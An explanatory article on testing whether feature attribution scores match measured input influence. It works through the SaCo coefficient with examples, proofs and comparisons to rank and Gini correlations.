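# Testing whether feature attribution scores match the ranking of input feature influence

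## Attribution scores, feature influence and the claim that they match

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a loan application. People use these scores to find out why a model behaved as it did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer who is looking for a misleading cue the model has learned. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and researchers have proposed using attribution methods to produce these statements. If the scores are wrong, the clinician relies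 on the wrong grounds and the developer fixes the wrong problem.

An experiment can check attribution scores by changing one part of the input, leaving the rest alone, and recording how much the output changes. If the scores reflect each part's influence, as people assume, changing a high-scoring part should change the output more than changing a low-scoring part.

### How methods arrive at a score

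A classifier takes an input and gives each class in a fixed list a probability, called its confidence in that class, with the probabilities summing to 1. For one photograph it might give 0.80 to "elephant" and divide the remaining 0.20 among the other classes, so "elephant" is the prediction to explain. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an input and a model and returns an attribution score for each input dimension, with a higher score for a more important feature. For pixels, researchers also call this score salience, and they usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

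Attribution methods compute their scores in very different ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes them in a common notation. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output changes when an input value changes by a tiny amount. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up that slope along a path from a reference input, such as a blank image, to the real one. Attention methods use the weights with which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, mixes information from different words or image patches. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. Shapley methods, which come from cooperative game theory, average the change in the output when a feature is added to each possible subset of the other features.

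Unlike these four methods, an older technique called occlusion directly measures the effect of removing one feature from the full input. It slides a patch across the image and scores each position by the drop in the output. Occlusion scores therefore match the results of a replacement experiment by construction, provided the experiment uses the same patches and fills them in the same way. Gradients and attention weights have no such guarantee. Shapley scores come closer, but they average a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features, whereas the replacement experiment covers only the case in which all the others are present.

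### Replacement and influence

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so experimenters can't just remove a pixel and have to put another value in its place. Common choices for this replacement are the mean colour of the image, zero or, for text, a special mask token. Since an image has many thousands of pixels, experimenters usually work with feature groups, which are sets of pixels that they score and disturb as one unit.

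Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, take the score of a group to be the sum of the scores of its pixels and replace the whole group with the mean value of the image. The influence of the group $G$ is then the drop in confidence:

$$\text{influence}(G) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{G \to r})$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicts for it, and $x_{G \to r}$ is $x$ with group $G$ replaced by $r$. Influence is positive when the replacement lowers the model's confidence in $\hat{y}$, and negative when it raises that confidence, which means the original group was lowering it.

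The class in the formula stays fixed. If the model classifies the altered photograph as "rhinoceros", the formula still uses its confidence in "elephant". Each group is put back into the picture before the next one is removed, unlike in deletion-based evaluation, where the removals accumulate.

Suppose now that the photograph, with its confidence of 0.80 in "elephant", consists of four groups of equal size. Equal size matters because a group's score is a sum, and a larger group would collect a larger score merely by having more pixels in it. The attribution method and the replacement experiment give these results:

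| Group | Attribution score | Confidence after replacement | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 6 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| D | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The scores fall steadily from A to D, but the influences drop sharply at B, rise at C and fall again at D. Group B has the second-highest score but the smallest influence. The other three groups are in the same order by score and by influence.

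### Faithfulness and the two-part claim

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model does. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can look up the model's reasons and compare them with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, argues that all assessments of faithfulness rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, so verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Influence is one such proxy. It is based on the model's own behaviour, but it assumes that replacing a group is a fair way to find out what the group did.

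Wu and colleagues derive two claims that an experiment can refute from what they call the core assumption behind explanation methods, that the size of a score indicates the size of the effect to expect. The first is that pixels with higher scores should influence the model's prediction more than pixels with lower scores. The second is that the further apart two groups of pixels are in score, the further apart they should be in influence.

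Group B contradicts the first part of the claim when compared with either C or D. It also contradicts the second part, because A and C differ more in attribution score than A and B do (5 points versus 4) but less in influence (0.10 versus 0.25).

The second part is there because scores give the size of the gap between features as well as their order. A method that gives B a 6 and C a 5 barely separates them, so one might put a reversed measurement down to rounding. But the method places B and D 5 points apart, so on this reasoning getting that pair wrong is more serious. Wu and colleagues therefore designed their coefficient, SaCo, to penalize a wrongly ordered pair more when its attribution gap is larger.

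### Sign, order and proportion

The claim that scores "match" influence can mean any of three things, each requiring more information from the score than the last.

The least demanding version of the claim is that the sign is right, meaning that features that support the prediction get positive scores and features that suppress it get negative ones. All four groups in the example pass, including B, because every score and every influence is positive. But even this version can fail. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined BUTD, a 2018 model that answers questions about pictures. They removed the 10% of image regions with the largest attention weights and found numerous cases in which the model became more confident in its original answer. In some of those cases the attention weights tracked the importance of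 the regions very well, but the regions were working against the answer. Raw attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a feature as suppressing.

A claim about order is true only if a higher score always goes with a larger influence, whatever the amounts, and B does not meet this condition. This claim is the first half of what Wu and colleagues propose, and it is arguably what most people rely on when they pick out the brightest region of a heatmap.

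Attribution scores can rank features correctly and still get the sign of their influence wrong. Two features with scores of 4 and 2 and influences of 0.10 and −0.10 are in the right order, but the second has a positive score and a suppressing effect. Measurements on recent models also show this difference. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports separate figures for importance and direction across 116 features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components). In the linear arm of the experiment, the correlation between SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, and the measured effects was 0.256 for importance, which survived correction for multiple testing, and −0.054 for direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single figure for "faithfulness" would have hidden this difference,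 although 0.256 is a modest correlation and these are internal features rather than pixels or words.

The strongest claim is that scores are proportional to influence, so that twice the score means twice the influence. If A's 10 points correspond to an influence of 0.30, each point corresponds to 0.03, and B, C and D should have influences of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.03. C's measured influence of 0.20 is fairly close to its predicted value, but D's 0.10 is more than three times too large. The proportions therefore fail even without B, since the scores of A, C and D are in the ratio 10:5:1 and their influences are in the ratio 3:2:1. The second half of the claim by Wu and colleagues is stronger than a claim about order but weaker than one about proportion, because it compares the sizes of gaps without specifying how much confidence each point represents. Scores exactly proportional to influence would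 satisfy both halves of the claim and also have the right signs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The scores must therefore predict the size of each effect, whereas proportional scores need only match the ratios between effects. The definition also requires that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. For example, a test that masks words is valid only for a model trained on masked text.

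Researchers disagree about how much of this a method's scores should have to satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the same list of scores can be used to predict changes, rank features or select a few of them, and that nothing in the list determines which use is intended.

### Plausible heatmaps and agreeing methods

An explanation that looks right to people is usually called plausible, but it may not be faithful. Suppose that group B covers the elephant's face. Most people would think a high score there looks right, but the influence of B would still be 0.05. Sarpong and Commey raise the same problem with tests that compare a heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, because a heatmap can fit the outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

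In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on unrelated photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a coloured square in the corner that often indicated the correct class. They then trained two image classifiers with extra objectives meant to steer them towards the clothing. The objectives that acted directly on the attribution scores raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on images cut down to the clothing itself raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, where the shortcut could be separated from the object. Neither better accuracy nor better plausibility reliably brought higher faithfulness in tests that disturb the input. Because the training changed the models along with their heatmaps, the experiment does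 not compare good and bad explanations of one fixed model. But it does show that faithfulness can't be inferred from a heatmap's agreement with human annotation.

Agreement between explanation methods is also different from a match between attribution scores and feature influence, but the two are easier to confuse because agreement between independent sources is normally evidence. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool that shows the results of three popular methods side by side, treats their agreement as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust. Methods do not often agree, however. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

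Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each result may be correct for the rule used to fill in absent features. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a small example in which a feature enters the model simply as twice its value. One rule returns exactly that contribution, while another, which accounts for the feature's correlation with a second feature, also returns a curved term.

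Attribution methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong about influence. Sarpong and Commey consider the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the curve has nearly flattened out and its slope is about 0.034. The plain gradient gives the feature a score of 0.034, and so does the common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input value. However, replacing the feature with zero lowers the output by 0.993. Suppose a second feature, also equal to 1, adds a tenth of its value to the output. Both methods give it a score of 0.1 and rank it above the first feature, although replacing it with zero lowers the output by only 0.1.

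## Pairwise comparison of feature groups

The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) compares attribution scores with influences and gives one number per image. Wu and colleagues presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2024 as a test for explanations of vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use the transformer architecture. For every pair of pixel groups, SaCo checks whether the group with the higher score also has the greater influence, and weights the result by the attribution gap, the difference between the two groups' scores.

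### The procedure

For one image, one model and one explanation method, the test runs as follows.

1. Compute an attribution score for every pixel, for the class the model predicts.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest and cut the sorted list into $K$ groups of equal size, $G_1$ to $G_K$. With $K = 10$, $G_1$ holds the top tenth of the pixels.
3. Add up the scores within each group to get the group's score, $s(G_i)$.
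4. Measure the influence of each group on its own, with the mean value of the image as the replacement.
5. Go through all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of groups. If the group with the higher score has an influence at least as large as the other group's, add the attribution gap to a running total. If its influence is smaller, subtract the gap.
6. Divide the total by the sum of all the gaps.

As a formula, the coefficient is

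$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,[s(G_i) - s(G_j)]}{\sum_{i<j} [s(G_i) - s(G_j)]}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $\text{influence}(G_i) \geq \text{influence}(G_j)$ and −1 otherwise. The sorting in step 2 ensures that no gap is negative. The result is 1 if every pair is in the expected order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

Grouping features keeps the computation manageable. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so testing each one separately would take more than 50,000 model runs and yield about 1.26 billion pairs. Ten groups take eleven runs, including one for the unaltered image, and yield 45 pairs. However, the choice of $K$ affects the coefficient.

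Because the groups come from a sorted list, they need not be connected regions of the picture. The top tenth might consist of the elephant's ear, part of its trunk and a stray patch of grass. The groups also depend on the explanation method. If two methods sort the pixels differently, the experimenter replaces different sets of pixels for each, so their coefficients are based on different measurements of the same picture.

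### The four-group example

The photograph with groups A to D has six pairs:

| Pair | Attribution gap | Influences | Expected order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.30 and 0.05 | holds | +4 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.30 and 0.20 | holds | +5 |
| A and D | 9 | 0.30 and 0.10 | holds | +9 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.05 and 0.20 | fails | −1 |
| B and D | 5 | 0.05 and 0.10 | fails | −5 |
| C and D | 4 | 0.20 and 0.10 | holds | +4 |

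The gaps add up to 28. Pairs in the expected order account for 22 points and the two order violations for 6, so

$$F = \frac{22 - 6}{28} \approx 0.57$$

The coefficient is $F = 1 - 2V$, where $V$ is the share of the total gap that comes from order violations. Here $V$ is 6/28, or about 21%. A coefficient of 0 means that violations make up half of the total gap.

Wu and colleagues took inspiration from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from 1938 that counts every pair equally. For the same data, tau would be (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. SaCo is higher because one of the two violations, between B and C, involves the smallest gap in the table.

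The weighting also lets a single high-scoring group dominate the result. The three pairs that include group A account for 18 of the 28 points. If A has the largest influence, the coefficient cannot fall below (18 − 10)/28, or 0.29, even if B, C and D come out in exactly the reverse order. If A had a score of 100 instead of 10, this minimum would rise to 0.93. So for a heatmap with one very bright area and little else, SaCo mostly tests whether that area matters more than the rest of the picture, and the result depends little on the order of the remaining features.

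The coefficient also does not fully test the second half of the claim that Wu and colleagues start from, that groups further apart in score should be further apart in influence. It weights each pair by the gap in attribution score, but it takes into account only which group has more influence, not how much more. Suppose the influences of A, B, C and D were 0.30, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. Every pair would be in the right order, so the coefficient would be 1, even though B and D, 5 points apart in score, would differ by only 0.02 in influence, while A and B, 4 points apart, would differ by 0.18.

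### Rescaling and shifting the scores

Explanation methods produce scores on different scales, and software often rescales them to the range from 0 to 1 before drawing a heatmap. A useful test should give the same result before and after this rescaling. SaCo meets this requirement, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Multiply every pixel's score by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the groups stay the same. The experimenter then replaces the same pixels and measures the same influences, which means that every $c_{ij}$ keeps its value. A group of $n$ pixels now has the score

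$$s'(G_i) = a\,s(G_i) + nb$$

and the gap between two groups is

$$s'(G_i) - s'(G_j) = a\,[s(G_i) - s(G_j)]$$

The constant $nb$ cancels because all groups have the same number of pixels. If $a$ is positive, it multiplies every gap in both the numerator and the denominator of $F$, so it cancels too and $F$ does not change. If $a$ is negative, the sorting order reverses and, as long as no two groups have equal influence, the coefficient changes sign.

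Wu and colleagues considered weighting each pair by the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference, since a ratio captures how many times more important one group is supposed to be than another. They rejected it because normalization distorts ratios. In the example, A's score is 10 times D's. Subtracting 1 from each group's score and dividing by 9 makes the scores run from 0 to 1. The ratio of A to D then becomes infinite, while the coefficient based on differences is still 0.57. The subtraction causes this distortion, since multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change their ratios. But normalizing to a fixed range usually involves such a shift, and pairs that include a group with a score close to zero would then outweigh all the others.

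SaCo cannot test the sign of a score, because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves the coefficient unchanged. Subtracting 5.5 from each group's score in the example gives 4.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −4.5. The negative scores imply that C and D suppress the prediction "elephant", although both groups support it, and the coefficient is still 0.57. SaCo therefore misses a polarity violation unless it also changes the order of the scores, so checking the direction of an effect requires another test.

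The proof covers only linear changes to the scores. Squaring the four group scores gives 100, 36, 25 and 1. The gaps now total 308, of which the two violations account for 46, so the coefficient rises to 0.70 although neither the ranking nor any influence has changed. Taking absolute values and setting negative scores to zero are also nonlinear, and they can alter the ranking as well. Two laboratories that post-process the same heatmaps differently can therefore report different coefficients for the same method.

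### Ties and small differences

In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, a pair counts as correctly ordered when the group with the higher attribution score has at least as much influence as the other. When the two influences are tied, the full attribution gap therefore counts in the heatmap's favor. If a classifier returns the same answer with the same confidence for every picture, replacing any group has zero influence, so every pair is a tie and any heatmap whose scores vary receives a perfect coefficient of 1. Even random attribution would receive a 1, although its coefficient averages zero when there are no ties.

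Exact ties should be rare when a program stores confidences to many decimal places. They become more likely when a model's confidence is so high that the stored value stays at 1, or when someone rounds the confidences before comparing them. Rounding to two decimals is harmless in a table, but doing it before the comparison can make small violations count as successes.

Ties in the attribution scores are less of a problem, because two groups with equal scores have a gap of zero and add nothing to either sum. But if all groups have equal scores, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

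Near-ties are the more practical problem, because the algorithm has no margin for differences too small to mean anything. Suppose that group B's influence were 0.09 instead of 0.05. It would still be below D's 0.10, so the pair would lower the coefficient just as much, leaving it at 0.57. If a change of two percentage points in one confidence then raised B's influence to 0.11, B would rank above D, the pair would contribute +5 instead of −5, and the coefficient would rise from a middling 0.57 to an excellent 0.93.

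Rerunning the model would not reveal this fragility, because a trained classifier normally returns the same output for the same input. The uncertainty comes from choices the experimenter could reasonably have made differently, such as the replacement colour or the number of groups. Averaging over many pictures evens out such jumps if they go in both directions, but a coefficient for a single picture needs caution, even though it is reported to two decimal places.

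### Which parts of an attention-based explanation help

Wu and colleagues used the coefficient to find out what makes explanations from attention weights more or less faithful. The models they chose split a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and process them in a series of layers, each with its own attention weights. The simplest explanation shows the last layer's weights, which feed most directly into the classification, as a heatmap over the picture.

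One possible improvement is to combine the weights from all layers, since a patch in the last layer already contains information that earlier layers moved there from elsewhere. Another is to use gradients, which measure how strongly the predicted class's score responds to each attention weight. Unlike attention weights alone, gradients depend on which class one wants to explain.

Wu and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two additions, which is called an ablation. The figures are averages over three models from 2021 (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with $K = 10$. The last column shows each coefficient converted into the average share of the total attribution gap that comes from order violations.

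| Layers used | Gradients | SaCo | Share of gap in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | no | 0.1835 | 41% |
| All | no | 0.2453 | 38% |
| Last only | yes | 0.3783 | 31% |
| All | yes | 0.4558 | 27% |

Adding gradients raised the coefficient more than combining layers did. Gradients raised it by 0.19 (106%) when the explanation used only the last layer and by 0.21 (86%) when it used all layers. Combining the layers raised it by 0.06 without gradients and by 0.08 with them. The two additions therefore help roughly independently of each other. Wu and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation needs information about both the specific class and the whole path through the model.

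Three of the four combinations correspond to published methods. Last-layer attention is Raw Attention, combining the layers gives Rollout, and using both additions gives Transformer-MM. The same values appear in the paper's comparison of ten explanation methods, where Transformer-MM had the highest coefficient, 0.4558. Two forms of relevance propagation were barely above zero, at 0.0120 and 0.0155, and Integrated Gradients reached 0.1647. Using gradients therefore does not by itself guarantee a high coefficient, though it helped when the gradients refined attention weights.

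The ablation is a fair comparison in that it changes only the explanation, not the models or pictures. But adding gradients can change both the order of the scores and how concentrated they are, and SaCo's weights depend on that concentration. Part of the improvement could therefore come from moving weight onto pairs that are easy to get right. An unweighted count for the same four variants would separate the two effects. Even with the best variant, violations account for more than a quarter of the total gap, on models that are now five years old.

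Researchers have since used the coefficient to evaluate new methods. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) reports improvements over Transformer-MM of 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, depending on the dataset. The gains were 9.7% to 43.0% on Faithfulness Correlation, but only 1.8% to 10.8% on Pixel Flipping, a deletion-based test. These relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting values. A 30% improvement adds 0.03 to a coefficient of 0.10 and 0.15 to a coefficient of 0.50, and only the larger change would remove a substantial share of the violations.

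### A model with a continuous output

The pairwise comparison only needs a number for each group that measures how much the output changed. This can be a drop in a classifier's confidence, but the model doesn't have to be a classifier. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) adapts SaCo to RhythmFormer, a transformer published in 2025 that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face. Blood flow causes slight colour changes in the skin, and RhythmFormer turns these into a waveform with one value per video frame. It doesn't predict a class, so the change in its output can't be measured as a drop in confidence.

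Chen and Nordling measure the influence of a group as the mean absolute difference between two waveforms, the one the model produces for the original clip and the one it produces after the replacement:

$$\text{influence}(G) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| \Phi(x)_t - \Phi(x_{G \to r})_t \right|$$

Here $\Phi(x)_t$ is the model's output for frame $t$, $T$ is the number of frames (160 in this study), and the replacement $r$ is the mean intensity of each colour channel over the clip. The formula uses the model's own output as the reference instead of the person's true pulse, so it measures what the model relies on, regardless of whether the model is right. If the true pulse were the reference, a group could look influential because removing it made the prediction worse, or unimportant because the prediction was already bad.

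They also define a group's score as the mean of its pixel scores, whereas Wu and colleagues use the sum. For groups of equal size, using the mean divides every score by the same number, so by the proof above it cannot affect the coefficient.

Taking absolute differences means that influence can no longer be negative, and a group that raises the waveform counts the same as one that lowers it. This suits the four explanation methods in the study, whose scores are all zero or more. A method with signed scores might correctly give a region a large negative score, but the sorting would then place that region in the last group, and the test would count its large influence as a violation. Such a method would need its scores converted to absolute values before the test.

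The measure is also sensitive to changes in the waveform that do not affect the heart rate. Chen and Nordling compute the rate from the strongest frequency in the waveform between 45 and 150 beats per minute. If replacing a group halved the height of the wave but kept its rhythm, the group would have a large influence by this definition, even though the heart rate would stay the same. Someone who wants to explain the heart rate itself would have to define influence as the change in that rate.

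#### Results on 141 clips

The test data come from UBFC-rPPG, a set of one-minute videos of people sitting still. Chen and Nordling trained the model on 30 videos and cut the other 12, one per person, into 141 clips of a little over five seconds. They used eight groups, which makes 28 pairs per clip.

Raw attention and rollout work much as they do for image classifiers. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and computes how much can flow from each part of the input to the output. Beyond Intuition corrects rollout for how much information each position passes on, then multiplies the result by a gradient-based map. For each method, Chen and Nordling also computed skin coverage, the fraction of the total attribution that falls on the person's face and neck. The table gives medians over the clips. Its skin coverage values are for the finer of the model's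 two kinds of attention map.

| Method | Skin coverage | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Rollout | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Attention flow | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.83 | 0.92 |

These coefficients are far above the best value in the ImageNet ablation, 0.4558, but the two sets of results are not comparable. They differ in task, model, definition of influence and number of groups, and one set consists of medians and the other of means. The study also reports no coefficient for random attribution. A fixed heatmap that marks the centre of the frame would be an even more informative baseline, since the face is probably there in every clip. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.85 comes from tracking the model's reasoning in a particular clip and how much the methods would score just by highlighting the face.

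Differences between the methods are easier to interpret because the model and the clips are the same. Beyond Intuition scores best on both measures. Among the others, attention flow puts much less of its attribution on skin than raw attention does, yet their SaCo coefficients are nearly identical. There is a known reason why rollout would spread its scores too widely. In each layer, RhythmFormer keeps only the 40 strongest connections for each region and sets the rest to zero, but rollout multiplies the layers together, which restores every excluded connection through intermediate steps. The restored connections make up about 48% of the total weight between different positions.

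Chen and Nordling infer that this leakage makes the heatmap harder to interpret but not less faithful. The coefficients are consistent with that view, but also with the explanation that eight large groups are too coarse to show where the leaked attribution ends up.

#### Faithfulness and accuracy

Chen and Nordling found no relationship between the SaCo coefficient and how well the model estimated the heart rate, although they had expected the coefficient to be higher for clips with good estimates. For all four methods, the rank correlation between SaCo and the error in heart rate was at most 0.04 in absolute value, with p-values of 0.66 or more. Skin coverage, by contrast, correlated modestly with waveform quality, at 0.31 for rollout and 0.24 for Beyond Intuition.

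They explain the missing correlation by saying that faithfulness and accuracy are separate properties. A model can rely on a region that carries hardly any pulse signal, and an explanation that shows this reliance is faithful even though the prediction is poor. This follows from how they defined influence, and it is a good reason not to use SaCo to check whether a model works. The missing correlation is weak evidence, though, because the model's heart-rate error was close to zero for most people in this dataset, and a correlation is hard to detect when errors hardly vary. The 141 clips also come from just 12 people, so they are not independent observations.

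#### One clip with a negative coefficient

A method's median doesn't show how badly it can do on individual clips. Beyond Intuition had the highest median, but its coefficients were negative on several clips. Chen and Nordling note that rollout or attention flow may be better when results need to be stable from clip to clip.

Chen and Nordling looked more closely at the clip with Beyond Intuition's lowest coefficient, −0.53. At that value, pairs in the wrong order account for about 77% of the total attribution gap, so regions with high scores tended to matter less than regions with low ones. The other three methods' coefficients on this clip were close to zero, between 0.03 and 0.15. The person rubs an eye in 6 of the clip's 160 frames. They replaced those six frames with neighbouring ones and reran the whole analysis. Beyond Intuition's coefficient rose to 0.76 and the other methods' to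 around 0.8.

Four different methods improved together, which suggests that the problem was in the clip and not in any one method. The case also illustrates how a low coefficient can help an investigator find a problem in the input. Chen and Nordling call it illustrative, not confirmatory. Replacing the frames changed both the heatmaps and the measured influences, so it is unclear from the result which of the two was wrong. They also chose the clip because it had the lowest coefficient, and almost any change to such an extreme case might raise it. Replacing six undisturbed frames of the same clip would be a simple test of whether the hand was responsible.

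## Ways of counting violations

SaCo weights each pair of groups by its attribution gap, but there are several other ways to combine the same scores and influences into one number. Shanklin and colleagues separate three choices in any test of faithfulness: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into a single result. Two tests with the same altered inputs use the same measurements but can still rank explanations differently.

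### Equal pairs, ranks and sizes

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share of reversed pairs. For the elephant photograph, it is 0.33. It gives every reversed pair the same weight, whether the two scores differ by 9 points or 0.01.

Spearman's rho starts from ranks. *A Unified Approach to Construct Correlation Coefficient Between Random Variables* (2018) defines it as the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the two quantities. Counting from the lowest, groups A to D have the score ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the influence ranks 4, 1, 3 and 2. When there are no ties, one can compute rho from the differences $d$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ groups:

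$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 4 + 1 + 1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.40$$

Rho also has a pairwise form, which makes it easier to compare with tau and SaCo. Each pair has a weight equal to the number of places between its two groups in the ranking by score. The violation between B and C has a weight of 1 because they are neighbours, and the violation between B and D has a weight of 2. The weights of all six pairs add up to 10. The violations make up 3 of that and the other pairs 7, so rho is again $(7 - 3)/10 = 0.40$.

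The Pearson correlation uses the actual sizes of the scores and influences to measure how close their relationship is to a straight line. For the photograph, it is 0.67.

Suppose a second explanation method gives A, B, C and D the scores 10, 8, 9 and 0. Only B and D are now in the wrong order, so tau rises to 0.67 and rho to 0.80. But B and D are 8 points apart, and the gaps across all pairs total 31, so SaCo falls from 0.57 to 0.48. An experimenter would therefore choose the second method if they counted pairs equally, but the first if they weighted pairs by attribution gap. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent when they can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

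### Spacing alone can change the verdict

Squaring the photograph's scores raised SaCo to 0.70 without changing the ranking, and other changes to the distances between scores can change SaCo much more. In the next table, the influences of A, B, C and D stay at 0.30, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, and the scores always fall from A to D. Only the distances between the scores change.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Kendall | Spearman | SaCo | Pearson |
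|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 10, 6, 5, 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Tau and rho are unaffected by the change because they depend only on ranks. *On Correlation Coefficients* (2024) notes that any increasing transformation of either quantity leaves both coefficients unchanged. SaCo, however, goes from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement.

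To see why, break each attribution gap into steps between neighbouring scores. The gap between A and C, for example, is the step from A to B plus the step from B to C. The step from A to B is part of three pairs, all in the expected order. The step from B to C is part of four pairs, two of them violations, so its contributions cancel. The step from C to D is part of three pairs, one of them a violation. If the three steps have the sizes $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, then

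$$F = \frac{3g_1 + 0g_2 + 1g_3}{3g_1 + 4g_2 + 3g_3}$$

A large first step pushes the coefficient towards 1, and a large second step pushes it towards 0. The choice of steps can therefore produce any value in between without changing the ranking or the measurements.

A developer can exploit this by sharpening the heatmap, for instance by raising every positive score to a high power. The brightest group then has nearly all of the attribution, and the coefficient approaches

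$$\frac{2R - n - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $R$ is the influence rank of the brightest group, with $n$ for the most influential. With ten groups, the limit is 1 if the brightest group has the most influence, 0.78 if it comes second and 0.11 if it comes fifth. Sharpening is therefore a bet on the top group. It lowers the coefficient of a method that usually picks the wrong one, but a method that usually picks the right one can gain a lot without ranking the other groups any better.

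There is still a good case for the weighting. Readers of a heatmap would probably agree with Wu and colleagues that a reversed pair is a worse failure when the gap in scores is large. Many heatmaps have a few bright areas on a nearly black background, and readers don't take the background to be ranked. Suppose that three of ten groups are bright and seven are almost equally dark. Then 21 of the 45 pairs compare one dark group with another. If the dark groups are in random order, tau averages only 0.53 even when all the other pairs are in the right order. SaCo would be close to 1, which seems fairer for a map that only singles out three groups.

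If one group really has far more influence than the rest, the sharper map is the more accurate one. But SaCo gives the sharper map a higher score whether or not this is so, because it doesn't account for how much more influence the brightest group has. Reporting tau or rho alongside SaCo requires no extra measurements. If SaCo rises between two versions of a method and tau doesn't, the spacing of the scores is the likely reason.

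### SaCo as a Gini correlation

Some algebra shows how SaCo is related to the rank correlations. Let $x_i$ be the score of group $i$ and $R_i$ the rank of its influence, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest, and suppose there are no ties. Each pair of groups contributes the gap between its scores to the numerator of SaCo, with a plus sign if the more influential group has the higher score and a minus sign if it has the lower one. In both cases, the contribution equals the score of the more influential group minus the score of the less influential one.

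So $x_i$ enters with a plus sign for each of the $R_i - 1$ groups with less influence, and with a minus sign for each of the $n - R_i$ groups with more. Its total coefficient is

$$(R_i - 1) - (n - R_i) = 2R_i - n - 1$$

The denominator adds up the same gaps with every sign positive. That is what the numerator would be if the influences were in the same order as the scores, so one only has to replace $R_i$ by $Q_i$, the rank of the score itself:

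$$F = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,(2R_i - n - 1)}{\sum_i x_i\,(2Q_i - n - 1)}$$

For the photograph, the coefficients in the numerator are 3, −3, 1 and −1, and those in the denominator are 3, 1, −1 and −3. This gives

$$F = \frac{30 - 18 + 5 - 1}{30 + 6 - 5 - 3} = \frac{16}{28} \approx 0.57$$

as before.

This ratio is the sample Gini correlation, which Schechtman and Yitzhaki introduced in 1987 in *A Measure of Association Based on Gini's Mean Difference*. Economists use it to study, for example, how an asset affects the risk of a portfolio. Sang, Dang and Zhao (2018), in *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Methods for Gini Correlations and their Equality Testing*, give it both as a ratio of sums over pairs and in the rank form above. They describe its properties as a mixture of those of Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, and the formula reflects this by using the sizes of the scores but only the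 ranks of the influences.

If the scores are equally spaced, their sizes add no information to their ranks. In that case $x_i = a + bQ_i$ with $b > 0$. The coefficients $2R_i - n - 1$ add up to zero, so $a$ drops out, and $b$ cancels between numerator and denominator. This leaves the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the variance of the ranks, which is Spearman's rho. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the photograph has a SaCo of 0.40, equal to its rho. Any difference between SaCo and rho for a given heatmap therefore comes entirely from uneven spacing of the scores.

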